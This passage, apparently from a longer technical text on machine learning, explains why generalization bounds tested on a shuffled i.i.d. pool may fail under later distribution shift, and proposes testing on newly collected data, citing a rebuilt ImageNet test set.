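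High error on a new source or new classes counts against a domain-adaptation or few-shot bound if it exceeds the stated limit and the bound's assumptions hold, but it does not count against an ordinary bound.

### What a shuffled pool cannot test

Random samples from one shuffled pool satisfy the i.i.d. assumption by construction. Choosing the old classes at random likewise satisfies the assumption, made in some theories, that classes are a random sample. A bound could pass every test on such data and still fail in use, where later data may follow a different distribution.

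A more realistic test would fix the network and its bound, then measure the error on data that the team collects later by its usual methods. The rebuilt ImageNet test set described earlier allowed this kind of comparison, and existing models did clearly worse on it. Passing would be encouraging, but the test would cover only one of the many ways the data could change.
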